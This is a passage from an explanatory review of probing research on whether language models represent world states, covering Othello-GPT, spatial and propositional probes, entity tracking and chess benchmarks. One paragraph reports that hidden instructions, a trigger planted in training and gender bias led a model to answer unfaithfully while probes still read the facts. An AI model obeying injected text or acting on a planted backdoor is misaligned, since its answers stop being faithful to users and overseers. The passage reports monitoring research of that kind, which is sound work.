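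The training may also have been unreliable. Pretrained Flan-T5 had a higher error rate when trained on 200,000 random games (45.0%) than on 20,000 (25.4%), although more data should help. The study used default training settings, which may not have suited every model.

The last row is the most secure result. With the full set of random games, the starting weights made no visible difference to single moves. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate averaged 3.9% without pretraining and 4.7% with it. Findings about Othello networks trained from scratch may therefore also apply to language models trained on enough Othello, but this does not show that they apply to what language models learn from web text.

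### Reading a described scene

A more direct approach is to give a trained language model a description and probe its activations for the situation described. Tehenan and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model and sentences that placed one object above, below, in front of, behind or to one side of another. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

The researchers also tested whether the directions combined as they do in real space. They added the vector for "above" to the vector for "right" and compared the sum with the vector for "diagonally above and right". In the full activations, the average cosine similarity for such pairs was 0.40. It rose to 0.99 when they kept a few directions in which the relations varied most.

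Part of this neat geometry could come from the method. The usual first step in finding those directions is to subtract the average vector. With only two groups, this step alone makes the groups exact opposites, whatever the model has learned. The effect is weaker with more relations, and comparing the results with those from an untrained model would show how much it matters.

The probes' high accuracy is also less surprising because the sentences contain words such as "above", and a probe could succeed by detecting the word. The paper reports interventions in which the model used these directions to make its predictions, which is better evidence. A harder test would use a relation that the text only implies. For example, if the text says that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, the model should also represent the lamp as above the table.

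### Turning activations into statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tried to recover a whole set of facts from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. Their short texts described two people, each with a home country, an occupation and a favourite food.

The method has two steps. First, separate linear probes test each token's activations *Z* for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has a vector *u* for every possible value, such as "Laos", calculated from the average activations for that value. The probe outputs the value with the highest score *u* · *Z*, or no value if every score is below a threshold.

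This produces a list of words but doesn't show who lives where. The second step uses a set of directions along which a person's name and that person's attributes have similar activations. If "Laos" is closer to "Alice" than to "Bob" along these directions, the method outputs "Alice lives in Laos". Interventions confirmed that the model uses these directions to link people with their attributes.

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes on simple English sentences, then tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They scored each set of facts with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts two lists share by the number of distinct facts across both. If a text contains six facts and the method returns six with one wrong, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly.

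Instructions hidden in the text, a trigger planted during training, and gender bias each led the model to answer unfaithfully. In all three settings, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers. The model could therefore represent a described situation correctly and still give a wrong answer, much as a chess network can make an illegal move even when a probe can read the board position from it.

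These texts still have an important advantage over most stories. They state every fact directly, and none of the facts changes.

### Boxes whose contents change

Researchers were probing language models for representations of changing situations before Othello-GPT. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined BART and T5, which read an entire input at once. In one task, a text gave the starting contents of several beakers and then described changes to them. A probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that described its starting contents.

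*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) questioned such results. It tested the models' predictions instead of using probes, and found that the models seemed either not to capture the state or not to use it. Giving models the true state during training significantly improved their tracking.

Most current language models read from left to right, so the activations for an early word cannot change when later text describes an event. The models would have to store the updated state somewhere else. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* looked for this updated state in texts about seven boxes. A typical text lists what each box contains and then describes objects being put in, removed or moved. The model then has to state what one of the boxes contains.

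The researchers fitted two kinds of linear probe to CodeLlama-13B. The first predicted which box held each object, regardless of which box the question named. The second predicted only whether an object was in the named box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first was right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). The second was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%).

The model therefore seems to gather the relevant information once the question names a box, rather than keep an up-to-date record of every box. Probes on Othello-GPT, in contrast, can recover the entire board after each move.

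The reason may be that the box texts name every object that changes. To find what is in Box 1, a model can look back at the instructions that mention it. An Othello move does not name the discs it turns over, so a network has to work them out to predict legal moves reliably. If this is right, then when a text leaves some changes unstated, a language model might track them more like Othello-GPT does.

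The low score for the full set of boxes may also reflect a limit of linear probes, which can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. The researchers checked other tokens in the question and the full stop before it, but none gave better results.

They also found that when an object is removed, the model uses a general signal to suppress the object's name. This signal does not record which box the object left, so it could cause an error if another box contained an object with the same name. The researchers predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and confirmed them in the models' answers. Cancelling the signal partly fixed the problem.

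### Asking language models for a chess position

Chess allows a harder test because a list of moves determines the position without stating most of it. Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) tests whether language models can work out the exact final position from such a list. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) reports that the benchmark exposed failures to reconstruct positions after long sequences.

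Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, measured how these failures grow with game length. They cut 10,000 human games to lengths between 5 and 50 moves and asked GPT-4o to write down each final position. They then generated random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's version of the position and counted how many were also legal from the true position.

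The share fell from about 60% for the shortest games to 1.5% for the longest. The test is strict because one misplaced piece can make a whole sequence illegal. Harang and colleagues also note that prompt wording can substantially change the results.

Models that write out their reasoning do much better on shorter sequences. *ChessQA* has 1,100 questions about basic rules and positions, 300 of which give the model a position from the middle of a game and up to 15 further moves. GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of the 1,100 correctly, so even if all its errors were among these 300, it solved nearly nine in ten of them.

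A reasoning model such as GPT-5 can write down the board position and update it one move at a time. The text then stores part of the world state, so the model's activations may not contain a complete board. Othello-GPT has no such notes and must compute the board internally, so findings about its activations may be less relevant to a model that can write before answering.

Models still made errors because they misread the position. Wen and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5 misplaced a knight or invented pieces. When they added a list of pieces and their squares to the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the whole benchmark rose from 24.1% to 31.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 14.5% to 23.5%. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish games or beat a weak opponent consistently, with a clear gap between reasoning models and others.

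These results all involve models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. The results also measure only the models' answers, so even a perfect score from a newer model would not show how it represents the board.

### The dispute over learning from games

Biologists study fruit flies partly because the flies are easy to breed and share many mechanisms with other animals. Some researchers hope that small networks trained on board games can serve as similar model organisms for language models. Toshniwal and colleagues argued for using chess because it is simple and deterministic and its exact state is always known. Researchers can change a position and calculate exactly how a correct model should respond.

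Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a world representation that the network uses. But we can't infer from this one favourable case how often it happens in models trained on web text, or how much data is needed.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts much of the Othello evidence and agrees that the network uses its representation of the board. The original nonlinear probes did not convince her, because the probe itself might compute the board, but the later linear probes impressed her. She and her collaborators tried to disprove that later result and failed.

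Mitchell questions what kind of model Othello-GPT has learned. She thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions. She cites a 2024 blog post by student researchers who found that Othello-GPT seems to compute the board with many local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it updates three nearby squares. Some of these rules are unreliable or contradict each other, but together they usually give the right board.

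Mitchell calls this a "bag of heuristics" and points out that it could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models.

Othello-GPT has no tokens for the new squares on the larger board, so testing it there without further training is unfair. A better test would be to continue its training on 10 × 10 games and see whether it learns faster than a new network. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a world model. A set of local rules can produce an accurate representation that the network uses, even if it does not meet Mitchell's stricter standard. Mitchell notes that the term has no rigorous definition and recommends asking which questions a model can answer and how well it adapts.

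Even so, how the network computes the board matters for any comparison with language models. Twenty million random games contain many examples of almost every local pattern on 64 squares, so a large collection of narrow rules can work well. Web text cannot contain examples of every situation a story might describe. If Othello-GPT succeeds because its rules cover nearly all of its inputs, we can infer little from its accuracy about how language models handle unfamiliar situations.

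The evidence from language models is mixed on this point. The removal signal in the box experiment is the kind of shortcut Mitchell describes, since it works in ordinary cases and fails in others. The propositional probes suggest something more general, because they still worked when the same facts appeared in stories and in another language. But those facts never changed, while the box experiment required the model to track changes.
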